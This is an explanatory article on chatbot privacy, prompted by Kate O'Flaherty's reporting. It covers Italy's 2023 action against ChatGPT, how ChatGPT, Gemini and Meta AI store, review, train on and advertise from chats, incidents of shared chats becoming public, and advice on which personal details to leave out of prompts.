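# Kate O'Flaherty's consumer guidance on chatbot privacy: ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI

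## Who is Kate O'Flaherty, and what has she written about chatbot privacy?

Kate O'Flaherty is a freelance journalist who covers cyber security and privacy for publications in the UK and the US. Since 2023 she has written about the personal data that AI chatbots collect. People share work documents, health worries and private quarrels with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. The companies store those conversations, sometimes have people read them, and may use them to build later versions of the software. Users see almost none of this, so journalists, charities and regulators have tried to explain it to them.

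ITPro's author page *Kate O'Flaherty* lists well over a decade of experience and outlets including Wired, Forbes, the Guardian, the Observer, Infosecurity Magazine and the Times. Her listed specialisms are critical national infrastructure, cyber warfare, application security, and regulation as firms such as Facebook and Google collect more and more data. TechTarget's page of the same name also lists The Economist among her outlets. *Kate O'Flaherty, freelance journalist, cybersecurity*, a page from the public relations agency Babel PR, lists almost 20 years of experience, including editing and copywriting.

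Much of this work is for businesses. Her features for ITPro explain ransomware to small companies, discuss whether a business should worry about North Korean hackers, and set out what a British data protection bill would mean for smaller firms. The one on generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots, covers six security threats and how companies can reduce them. Raconteur's *Kate O'Flaherty* lists similar work, including a guide to public relations after a data breach. A company can act on such advice by buying different software, training its staff or renegotiating a contract, while someone using a chatbot at home can only change a few settings and choose what to type. Her best-documented article on chatbots is for home users.

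### The Observer article of April 2023

On 9 April 2023 the Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published O'Flaherty's "Cybercrime: be careful what you tell your chatbot helper…". The same day, the law firm Lewis Silkin posted a short note, *Ali Vaziri comments on the concerns about the growing abilities of chatbots* (2023), about comments that Vaziri, who was at the firm, made for the Guardian on the same subject. The note doesn't give the Guardian article's headline or author, so only the date, publisher and subject link it to O'Flaherty's article.

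The note describes growing concern about the privacy risks of chatbots. Chatbot companies insisted that they needed users' data to personalise their services, while others feared that the data would also be used for targeted advertising. Lewis Silkin connects that fear with Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which had begun little more than a week earlier. This account does not draw on the text of the Observer article or of O'Flaherty's July 2024 article for WIRED, so it attributes no particular advice to her.

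The article appeared at a tense moment. Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy*, described a "growing sense of panic" about AI in the last days of March. On Wednesday, Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and many others called for a pause of at least six months in developing more powerful models. On Thursday, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group, complained about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission, and the European Consumer Organisation asked regulators to investigate it. On Friday, Italy announced its ban on ChatGPT.

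### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The ban followed a data breach caused by a software fault, not a hacker. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, open-source software that OpenAI used to fetch user information from a cache (a temporary store that is faster to read than the main database).

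Requests to the cache shared a pool of connections. If the system cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually this produced an error, but sometimes the leftover data was the right type for the second request, and ChatGPT displayed it to the wrong person. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

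Strangers may have seen the first message of a new conversation as well as the titles. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached anyone else. It fixed the bug and apologised.

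On 30 March the president of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law under which an organisation needs a legal basis for handling data about identifiable people and must tell them what it does with it. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out the regulator's four grounds:

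- OpenAI failed to give proper notice to users, or to other people whose data it collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training, which means adjusting a model on data that may include users' conversations.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- Nothing checked that users had reached 13, the minimum age in OpenAI's own terms.

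The Italian regulator's objections to ChatGPT only partly concerned what users typed. The Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog’s temporary block on ChatGPT* quotes the English version of the announcement, in which the regulator objected to the "massive collection and processing of personal data" for training. Much of that data came from the open internet and included information about people who had never used ChatGPT, so they could not have kept it out by being careful about what they typed.

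OpenAI said it believed it complied with the law, and switched ChatGPT off in Italy. It had 20 days to respond and could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its global revenue, whichever was higher. Meyer found it unusual for a European privacy regulator to impose a ban at the same time as opening an investigation. OpenAI's managers met the regulator by video on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order. The regulator's panel ratified the order on 8 April, the day before O'Flaherty's article came out.

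Three days after that ratification, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures, and OpenAI had to carry out the first seven before the service could return. The table groups them with OpenAI's later answers, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records them.

| What the regulator required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
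| Explain the use of data for training, and show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Published a policy on training and linked its privacy policy from the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" as the basis |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Offered a form for objections and deletion requests, and an opt-out form for users |
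| Correct false personal data, or erase it where correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
| Ask users their age, and later verify it | 30 April for the question, 30 September for verification | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration, then chose an outside firm, Yoti, to verify ages |
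| Run an information campaign agreed with the regulator | 15 May | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements, to which the regulator objected because it had not agreed to them |

The second row had the widest effect on ordinary users. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent must ask people before using their data. A company that relies on legitimate interest claims that its reasons for using the data are strong enough without asking, and people who disagree have to object. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release about the April order, OpenAI could rely on either. It chose legitimate interest, so users who objected had to find the training opt-out, a setting or request that keeps a company from training future models on their chats.

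ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, and DW reported that the regulator welcomed its "enhanced transparency and rights for European users". The regulator continued its investigation, decided in November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million, and announced the fine that December. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis before training on personal data, and had fallen short on transparency, age checks and the information campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and promised to appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations in collecting users personal data*.

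OpenAI won its case on 18 March 2026, when the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country deals mostly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Italian authority had opened its case for a fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish infringements that were over by then. The court held that a case with no final decision yet has to move to the new lead regulator, whether the infringement is finished or continuing. It did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so it never ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

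Legal scholars have criticized the court's reasoning. *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the court never showed how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland has no such power, the judgment removes one regulator without replacing it, and nobody can punish what happened around ChatGPT's launch.

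The changes to the product lasted longer than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check within weeks of the ban, although the April 2023 age check relied on whatever users declared. According to the commentary, there was no other final decision by a European regulator on the launch period. It was written before the court published its reasons, when the Italian authority could still appeal.

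### The path of a message

The Italian case involved nearly every stage of what happens to a message after someone sends it. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help with a letter to the landlord and pastes in a rental contract containing two names, an address and the landlord's bank details.

The text first goes to the company's servers, and the company stores it. According to a privacy blog at Fordham University, the company can examine whatever users enter, and chatbots automatically collect other data about them. The tenant sees the exchange in the chat history, but that list only displays data the company holds. OpenAI's account of the 2023 breach mentions a database, a cache and logs.

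Temporary chats and memory change what happens at this stage. The company leaves a temporary chat out of the visible history and deletes it after a set period, but the chat still passes through the company's servers. With memory, the chatbot stores facts about a user and uses them in later conversations. If the tenant asks for a recipe a month later, the chatbot might still have details of the dispute with the landlord stored.

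A company's staff or contractors then read some of the conversations. According to Garante Privacy, OpenAI told the Italian regulator in May 2023 that it used outside workers to categorise data and instructed them to exclude personal information. The instruction limits what the workers pass on, but they still have to read the landlord's bank details to know to exclude them.

The contract may then be used for training. In the same 2023 reply, OpenAI named three sources of training data: public material from the internet, material licensed from third parties, and information from users or hired trainers. It said that it avoided websites holding large volumes of personal data and ran software to remove personal information during fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts an existing model. If the tenant has opted out, the contract should not be used for training, but the company still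 stores the conversation.

The last stage is deletion. Mozilla Foundation's *How to protect your privacy from ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* notes that having an account may give users access to privacy settings and a right to delete their data, which is one argument for signing up. But pressing "delete" first removes the chat only from the tenant's own view. The company's copies can last longer, for a retention period that varies by company. Deletion also doesn't undo any training already done on the chat. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, and the contract isn't stored among them as a file that an engineer could find and remove.

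The landlord has not agreed to any of this. Italy's 2023 order required OpenAI to give non-users, as well as users, a way to object, but a landlord can use it only after learning that the tenant pasted in the contract.

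## What do ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI keep, and what do the settings change?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all train on people's chats by default and let staff or contractors read some of them. ChatGPT has a separate switch for training, while Gemini has one switch that controls both training and chat history. Meta offers an objection form in the EU but no clear training opt-out elsewhere.

The table's ChatGPT column follows OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and related help pages, as they stood between late October and early December 2026. The Gemini column follows Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its attached questions and answers, last updated on 26 October 2026. The Meta AI column is the least certain because it combines several announcements and help pages, the oldest of which is Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023).

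| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Yes, on personal plans | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Yes |
| Training opt-out | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off "Keep activity" | Objection form in the EU, of unclear scope |
| Chat history after opting out | Stays | New chats no longer appear | No clear information |
| Temporary chat | No history or training; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | No training; Google keeps the chat for 72 hours | Incognito Chat, in gradual release since May 2026; Meta does not save the chat |
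| Memory | Has its own setting | Has its own setting | Users can delete remembered details |
| After the user deletes a chat | OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that reviewers have read stay for up to three years | No fixed period |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising | Ads on the Free and Go plans, which may draw on past chats | Google does not use chats for ads | Chats help choose ads in most regions |

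### What a training opt-out leaves in place

The American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all train on consumers' chats by default, but usually not on business customers' chats, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). The researchers read 28 of the companies' documents. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect any policies linked from its sign-up screens and settings.

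The study covers companies' written policies, which may differ from what their engineers do. The evidence on Amazon is also weaker than "all six" suggests. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and they listed Amazon's default as "Not Specified" in their summary table. Policies also change quickly. Anthropic switched to training by default in September 2025, and the researchers had to add that before publication.

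*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reached a similar result for five services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, worked from policies, help pages and screens collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. He left out Meta AI because Meta embeds it in WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, so its privacy also depends on how those platforms handle data.

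Christakis held up ChatGPT's opt-out as a benchmark because people who use it keep their full chat history. It still has gaps:

- It applies to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and it doesn't delete or hide saved ones.
- If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.
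- Voice mode has a separate control, and so does the extra material that OpenAI's coding tool Codex collects from a user's projects.
- During sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI may use content to improve its models even with the switch off.

Users give up more when they opt out of training in Gemini. With Keep activity on, Google saves chats, may train on them, and deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period. With it off, new chats disappear from the history and some connected apps, such as Google Workspace, stop working. Anyone who wants to return to a conversation later therefore has to leave training on. Christakis recommends letting users choose separately whether to save chats and whether to allow training.

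Turning off Keep activity doesn't stop storage either. Google holds each new chat for 72 hours, partly so that Gemini can use the last 24 hours as context and partly in case of a system failure. Feedback covers more in Gemini than in ChatGPT. If a user with the setting off reports a bad answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them. It may use this data to develop its models, and it keeps what reviewers read for up to three years.

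It is hard to say how much one person gains by opting out of training. Models can memorise text. Christakis cites Stanford and Yale researchers who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel by asking it to continue sentences from the book. But a stranger who wanted someone's private chat would usually have no sentence from it to start with, and Christakis found few documented cases of chatbots repeating identifiable private chats. For most users, the stored copy of their chats and the people who can open it are probably a more immediate risk.

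### Why Meta AI's choices depend on the region

Meta's objection form exists because of the GDPR's right to object, which Meta recognises for people in the EU and the UK. The United States has no comparable federal law. California's privacy law, which King and colleagues consider the strongest of the state laws, lets residents see, correct and delete their data and stop its sale, but doesn't prohibit companies from collecting it.

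In April 2025, Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on the public posts and comments of adults in the EU, and on people's questions to Meta AI. It notified users and linked to the objection form. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the form covers chats as well as public posts and comments. In the summary, users can object to the use of "public data", but the main text describes both posts and chats, then tells users they can object to data "being used in this way".

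The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a set of answers for the public, takes the narrower reading that people can object to training on their posts but not on their conversations with the chatbot. Europeans who have sent the objection form therefore can't rely on it to cover their chats.

Meta does not train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, so one member of a family group can pass on what the others wrote. The company added the exception for shared messages to the announcement in March 2026, almost a year after first publishing it.

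### Deleted chats and human readers

When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already stripped the chat of identifying details and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Deleting a Gemini chat doesn't remove any copy that a reviewer has already read. Google disconnects these copies from the user's account, so the user can no longer access them.

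Meta is vaguer about how long it keeps information. Its general policy, quoted by King and colleagues, is to keep information "as long as we need it" to provide its products, obey the law or protect its own or others' interests, so users can't work out when it will be deleted. In 2023 Meta introduced a command, "/reset-ai", that deletes a user's messages to its AI in Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp.

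Companies use human readers for two main jobs. Some judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and Google's reviewers also write better ones for the model to learn from. Others look into abuse and security incidents. Opting out of training mostly affects the first job. OpenAI lists four reasons its staff and contractors may read a chat, and opting out removes only model improvement. They can still read chats to investigate abuse, to give support or fix faults, and to handle legal matters. Google also allows human review for safety when Keep activity is off, and even in temporary chats.

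Google separates chats from accounts before it sends them to contractors, but the text itself may still identify someone, as the tenant's rental contract would. According to King and colleagues, contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters in 2025 that they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from chats they were shown.

Both OpenAI and Google tell users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis praised the bluntness of Google's warning, but argued that a warning doesn't release a company from its duty to protect what people type. Users can't find out whether a reviewer has picked their conversation. As an alternative, Christakis proposed a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, very little human access, and encryption that limits what the company itself can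 see.

Meta released something close to this two months later. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Incognito Chat saves nothing and processes messages in a secure environment that the company cannot see into. If it works as described, it protects users better than the temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini, where users must trust the company to keep its word. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* cautions that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from similar systems, and that no court has yet tested whether this one can withstand a subpoena.

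### Memory and advertising

ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training. If a user turns off only training, the chatbot can still remember details such as a divorce, and OpenAI can still train on conversations when only memory is off. Some of OpenAI's safety features may also use limited context from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off. A temporary chat creates no new memories, but it can draw on old ones if the user leaves personalisation on when starting it.

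Gemini may use sensitive details from past chats to personalise its answers. Users can see a summary of what it remembers by asking "What do you know about me?", and they can edit that summary. They have to delete a past chat to stop Gemini from drawing on it. Meta AI app users can remove a detail in the settings or by telling the chatbot to forget it.

ChatGPT can also use memories to choose ads, which OpenAI began testing in the United States on 9 February 2026. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free and Go plans may see ads. If personalisation is on, the choice of ad can depend on past chats and memories as well as the current conversation. Christakis found that personalisation was on by default. Turning it off doesn't remove the ads, which are then based on the current chat. Users on the Free plan can remove ads without paying if they accept fewer messages and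 features.

OpenAI doesn't share chats with advertisers, and it keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Meta (2025) announced in October that conversations with its AI would help choose the ads, posts and videos people see on its platforms, starting on 16 December. Its example was a chat about hiking that leads to ads for hiking boots. The change covered "most regions", but the announcement didn't name the exceptions. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* pointed out that they can't opt out. AI chats on WhatsApp don't affect ads on Facebook and Instagram unless the user has linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

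Meta promises not to base ads on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Debt, divorce and housing disputes aren't on that list. The promise also covers only ads, so it doesn't rule out using a chat about depression to recommend posts or videos.

Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. If the tenant had used Meta AI, Meta could have collected the landlord's details this way.

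Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and it promises to tell users clearly if that changes. It may well change, since Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported in August 2026 that Meta, Google and OpenAI were all exploring ways to advertise on their chatbots. OpenAI had just announced an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses, which would include information the user never typed into a chat.

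### Why privacy rankings disagree

Few people will read all these policies. Rankings offer a shortcut, but two of them seem to contradict each other about ChatGPT. Surfshark's *Meta AI, Google Gemini, and ChatGPT are top data collectors* (2026) put it among the worst apps for data collection, while Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) placed it second best of 13 services. Both firms gain when readers worry about their data, because Surfshark sells a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet traffic, and Incogni sells a service that removes people's details from data brokers' files.

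Surfshark compared the privacy labels of ten apps in Apple's App Store, where developers declare which types of data each app collects. Of 35 possible types, Meta AI's label listed 33, Gemini's 23 and ChatGPT's 17, while the average across the ten apps was 14. ChatGPT's label had listed 10 a year earlier, and the additions include approximate location, search history, audio, advertising data, and health and fitness data.

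A count like this gives every data type equal weight, so customer support messages and health data each add one to the total, however much of either the app collects. The labels also don't show whether a company trains on chats, how long it keeps them or who reads them.

Incogni scored 11 criteria between 15 June and 6 July 2026 and weighted them by its own judgement of their importance. A service could receive up to 9 risk points for what happens to chats, 8 for lack of transparency and 6 for collecting and sharing data. Surfshark bases its whole ranking on labels that are only part of that last group. ChatGPT did best on transparency, with the clearest explanations and an opt-out that is easy to find. Under this scoring, a company can collect a lot of data and still rank well if it explains its collection clearly.

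ChatGPT ranked second, behind Vibe from the French company Mistral AI, but its risk was not low. It scored about 12 out of a possible 23 points, where a higher score means more risk. Most services scored around 14, and the worst three scored 16 or more.

Both rankings have weaknesses in their evidence. Incogni contradicts itself on Anthropic, reporting in one place that the company trains on chats unless users opt out and in another that it does so only if they opt in. It also used California versions of policies where they existed, so its scores may not hold in Europe. Developers write their own app labels, and these can conflict. Incogni found that Microsoft declared no data collection or sharing for Copilot in Google's app store but declared both in Apple's.

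Surfshark found that Meta AI declared the most types of data, and Incogni likewise put it among the three riskiest services. These findings aren't fully independent, because Incogni's score also draws on the app labels. But Incogni also marked Meta down for a privacy policy so broad that readers can't tell which parts apply to the chatbot, and for mentioning a right to object to AI training without explaining how to use it.

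## How do private chats become public, and what should users leave out?

Privacy settings limit what a company does with a chat, but they do little once the user shares it. In 2025 and 2026, strangers could open thousands of conversations with Meta AI, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Muse, a newer assistant from Meta. In all four cases users had pressed a share button, but many seem to have expected a much smaller audience, or none.

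### The Discover feed

In April 2025, Meta launched a standalone Meta AI app with a Discover feed, a public stream of conversations and images that users had posted. Meta (2025) invited people to browse and adapt other users' best prompts, and promised that nothing would appear in the feed unless the user chose to post it. About a week later, Fast Company Middle East's *Meta’s AI social feed is a privacy disaster waiting to happen* warned that strangers might soon scroll through questions about embarrassing rashes and failing marriages.

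By mid-June, Meta AI's public feed contained confessions of affairs, medical questions, legal problems and tax records. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reports that its writer found such posts within minutes of signing up. Slashdot's *The Meta AI App Is a Privacy Disaster*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, lists requests for help with tax evasion and for character references that named people in legal trouble. The feed also carried audio recordings, and CPO Magazine reported that some seemed to include children's voices. Readers could sometimes click on a post to see its author's profile and picture.

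To publish a chat in the Meta AI app, the user tapped a Share button and then confirmed the post, and the app displayed a small disclaimer. According to Android Authority, many users seemed to think that Share saved the conversation privately. Habits from other apps may also have misled people. In ChatGPT, sharing creates a link to send to a chosen person, and on a phone it often opens a panel for picking an app or a contact, whereas sharing in the Meta AI app led to a public feed.

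City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta’s new AI app* reported that Meta responded that chats were private by default. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* reported that a spokesperson also said posting took several steps and that Meta had deliberately built some friction into the process.

That is a fair description of the software, since the reported cases began with a user's tap. But an extra tap only protects people who understand what they are confirming. The evidence that many users didn't understand comes mostly from the posts themselves, some of which may have been jokes or deliberate. Others are hard to explain that way. After a search for a woman went badly, one person asked the chatbot to "delete my number", but the request failed and also appeared in the feed. Someone who wanted a phone number deleted is unlikely to have published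 it on purpose.

Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition about the app, asked the company for four changes:

- Mark clearly when a prompt and its answer are about to become public.
- Explain sharing in plainer words, both at the moment of posting and wherever shared chats appear.
- Use familiar controls, such as a phone's standard sharing panel.
- Notify people who have already posted chats, and tell them how to delete the posts permanently.

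More than 10,000 people signed, and Meta contacted the foundation. Meta also added a warning that posts were "public and visible to everyone" and that it might suggest people's prompts in its other apps. Engadget found that the warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a chat. By 3 July, the Mozilla Foundation was asking Meta to make the warning permanent because the company had required it only "briefly". In undated tests for Make Tech Easier's *Master These Tricks to Keep Your Meta AI Chats Private*, the warning appeared only some of the time.

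The feed changed more than the warning did. In June 2025, text conversations became rarer and AI-generated images and videos took their place, though Engadget couldn't tell whether the change was permanent. A year later, Qué!'s *Meta AI lanza feed de noticias clickbait generado por IA* (2026) reported that Meta had replaced the public feed with AI-written clickbait articles. After questions from The Verge, Meta said it would withdraw the articles, according to PCWPlus' *A Meta saját AI-kattintásvadász hírekkel kísérletezett*. It isn't clear what replaced them.

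### Shared links and search engines

In the summer of 2025, people found ChatGPT users' conversations through Google, even though ChatGPT had no public feed. A user first had to create a shared link, a web address that opens a copy of a chat. The user then had to tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. The article cites Fast Company's count of almost 4,500 conversations in Google's results, some of which discussed mental health problems.

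OpenAI had let users make ChatGPT conversations discoverable on Google to help people find useful ones. It had removed the option by 5 August, when Morris (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI thought the risk of accidental oversharing outweighed the benefits and was trying to get the indexed chats out of search results.

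ChatGPT users took a more explicit step than Meta's by ticking a box about making their chats discoverable. Their chats were also less exposed in that they didn't carry the user's name, whereas a post in Meta's Discover feed could lead to a profile. But CPO Magazine noted that nobody seemed to have filtered out the personal details users had typed. A search engine can also bring a chat to someone looking for it, such as an employer who types in a job applicant's name, rather than to people browsing a feed.

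Even with the checkbox gone, anyone who has a shared link can open it and pass it on, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*. Users can't restrict a link to certain people or set an expiry date. Sharing a whole chat includes every message up to that point, but users can choose to share a single response instead. Deleting the link or the original chat takes down the shared page, but anyone who has already imported the conversation keeps a copy.

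Shared Claude chats appeared in Google search results in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that some contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Anthropic told Axios that it gave search engines no list of shared chats (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). The company said a search engine could find a link only after someone had posted it where the engine could see it, such as on a forum or social media.

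Anthropic had told users that "anyone with the link" could read a shared chat. This was accurate, but as TechSpot (2026) pointed out, the wording didn't make clear that search engines might list the page. Users could easily think it meant only the people they sent the link to.

A Muse user who sent a link to only one trusted person could still be exposed. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) describes how the security firm Claroc found the links. Each link contained a long random code that should have made it impossible to guess, but Meta put the code and the chat's title in the hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the computer to contact. When someone opened a link, their device looked up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Some companies record these lookups and sell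 access to searchable archives of them, so the archives contained everything needed to rebuild the link.

Claroc found more than 6,800 links to shared conversations with one query, according to Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026). The researchers opened a few hundred. Most were unremarkable, but some contained sensitive material, including a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a chief executive, and an investor's report with property addresses and mortgage amounts. The researchers didn't ask the owners whether they had meant to publish these, and found no evidence of misuse. Meta paused the sharing feature in October 2026 while it considered changes.

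Anyone who has shared chats can check for old links. ChatGPT lists them under "Data controls" in the settings, where users can delete them one at a time or all at once. Copying the useful paragraph into a message is safer than sending a link to the whole conversation.

### Courts, employers and stolen accounts

A chat can also reach other people even if the user never shared it. Courts can order a company to keep conversations or hand them over. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright case. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. The requirement to keep new chats ended that September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed,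 from users who had no part in the dispute.

An employer that provides chatbot accounts may also be able to search or export what staff type, depending on the product and the contract. It may monitor work laptops too, even when employees log in to personal accounts. Chats on business accounts are usually not used to train models, but that does not stop an employer from seeing what an employee asks about a grievance against a manager.

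A thief who gets into an account can read its whole chat history. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB reported that criminals were trading data stolen by malware from more than 100,000 devices with saved ChatGPT logins. Opting out of training doesn't protect the history, because ChatGPT still keeps it. A unique password and a second login step make theft harder, and deleting old chats or using temporary ones leaves a thief less to read.

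### What to leave out

Meta warned users to avoid sharing "personal or sensitive information", and OpenAI gives similar advice about shared links. Applied to everything typed into a chatbot, that advice would rule out most questions about health, money or family. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggested a more usable test in 2023, which was not to enter anything into a public chatbot that would cause problems if it became public. The table applies that test to the kinds of information people commonly paste into chats.

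| Leave out | Why | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, login codes and cryptocurrency keys | Anyone who reads them may be able to use them at once | The error message or the step that fails |
| Passport, tax and bank account numbers | They help a fraudster impersonate the owner, and some are hard to replace | The type of document or account |
| Names, birth dates and patient numbers in medical records | They tie a diagnosis to a person, who can't change their medical history after a leak | The relevant results, symptoms and medicines |
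| Other people's names and private details | They haven't agreed to it and will probably never find out | Their role, such as "my landlord" or "a colleague" |
| Confidential work | It may break a contract or expose a client | An invented example with the same structure, or a tool that the employer has approved |

The last column matters because a chatbot can only work with what it receives. Someone who asks "Is my contract fair?" without including any of the contract will get only general information about contracts. One way to decide what to keep is to ask whether changing a detail would change the answer. A tenant who wants help with a letter needs to mention the country, the rent and the wording of the disputed clause, because the advice depends on them. The landlord's name and bank details don't affect the advice, so the tenant can add them to the finished letter.

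Medical questions are harder, because many of the useful facts are also private. Suppose an invented patient, Daniel Price, receives a letter from a hospital clinic and types:

> I'm Daniel Price, born 3 March 1979, patient number 4471920. Dr Helen Marsh at Northfield Hospital wrote to me on 14 October. She says I have type 2 diabetes, my HbA1c is 58 mmol/mol and my eGFR is 52. She's put me on metformin, 500 mg twice a day, and I already take ramipril for blood pressure. I need new blood tests in three months. My wife Anna has it too. What does all this mean?

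He could ask this instead:

> I'm a man in my late 40s and have just been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. My HbA1c is 58 mmol/mol and my eGFR is 52. My doctor has prescribed metformin, 500 mg twice a day, and I already take ramipril for blood pressure. I need new blood tests in three months. What do these results mean, and what should I ask at my next appointment?

The second version drops his name, birth date, patient number, doctor and hospital, the date of the letter and his wife's diagnosis. It keeps both test results. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, and eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. If he left out the eGFR for privacy, the chatbot might miss something important, since doctors consider kidney function when they prescribe metformin. His approximate age helps too, because kidney function tends to decline as people get older.

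He should type these facts rather than upload a photograph of the letter, which would bring back everything he had removed.

A stranger who found only the second version would learn that a man in his late 40s has diabetes, high blood pressure and possibly a kidney problem, which describes a great many people. OpenAI or Google could still connect it to him because he is logged in to an account with his email address and perhaps his payment details. A neighbour might also recognise him if he mentioned his employer and his village earlier in the same conversation and then shared a link to all of it. If a disease is very rare, the diagnosis and an approximate age might be enough to identify a patient without a name.
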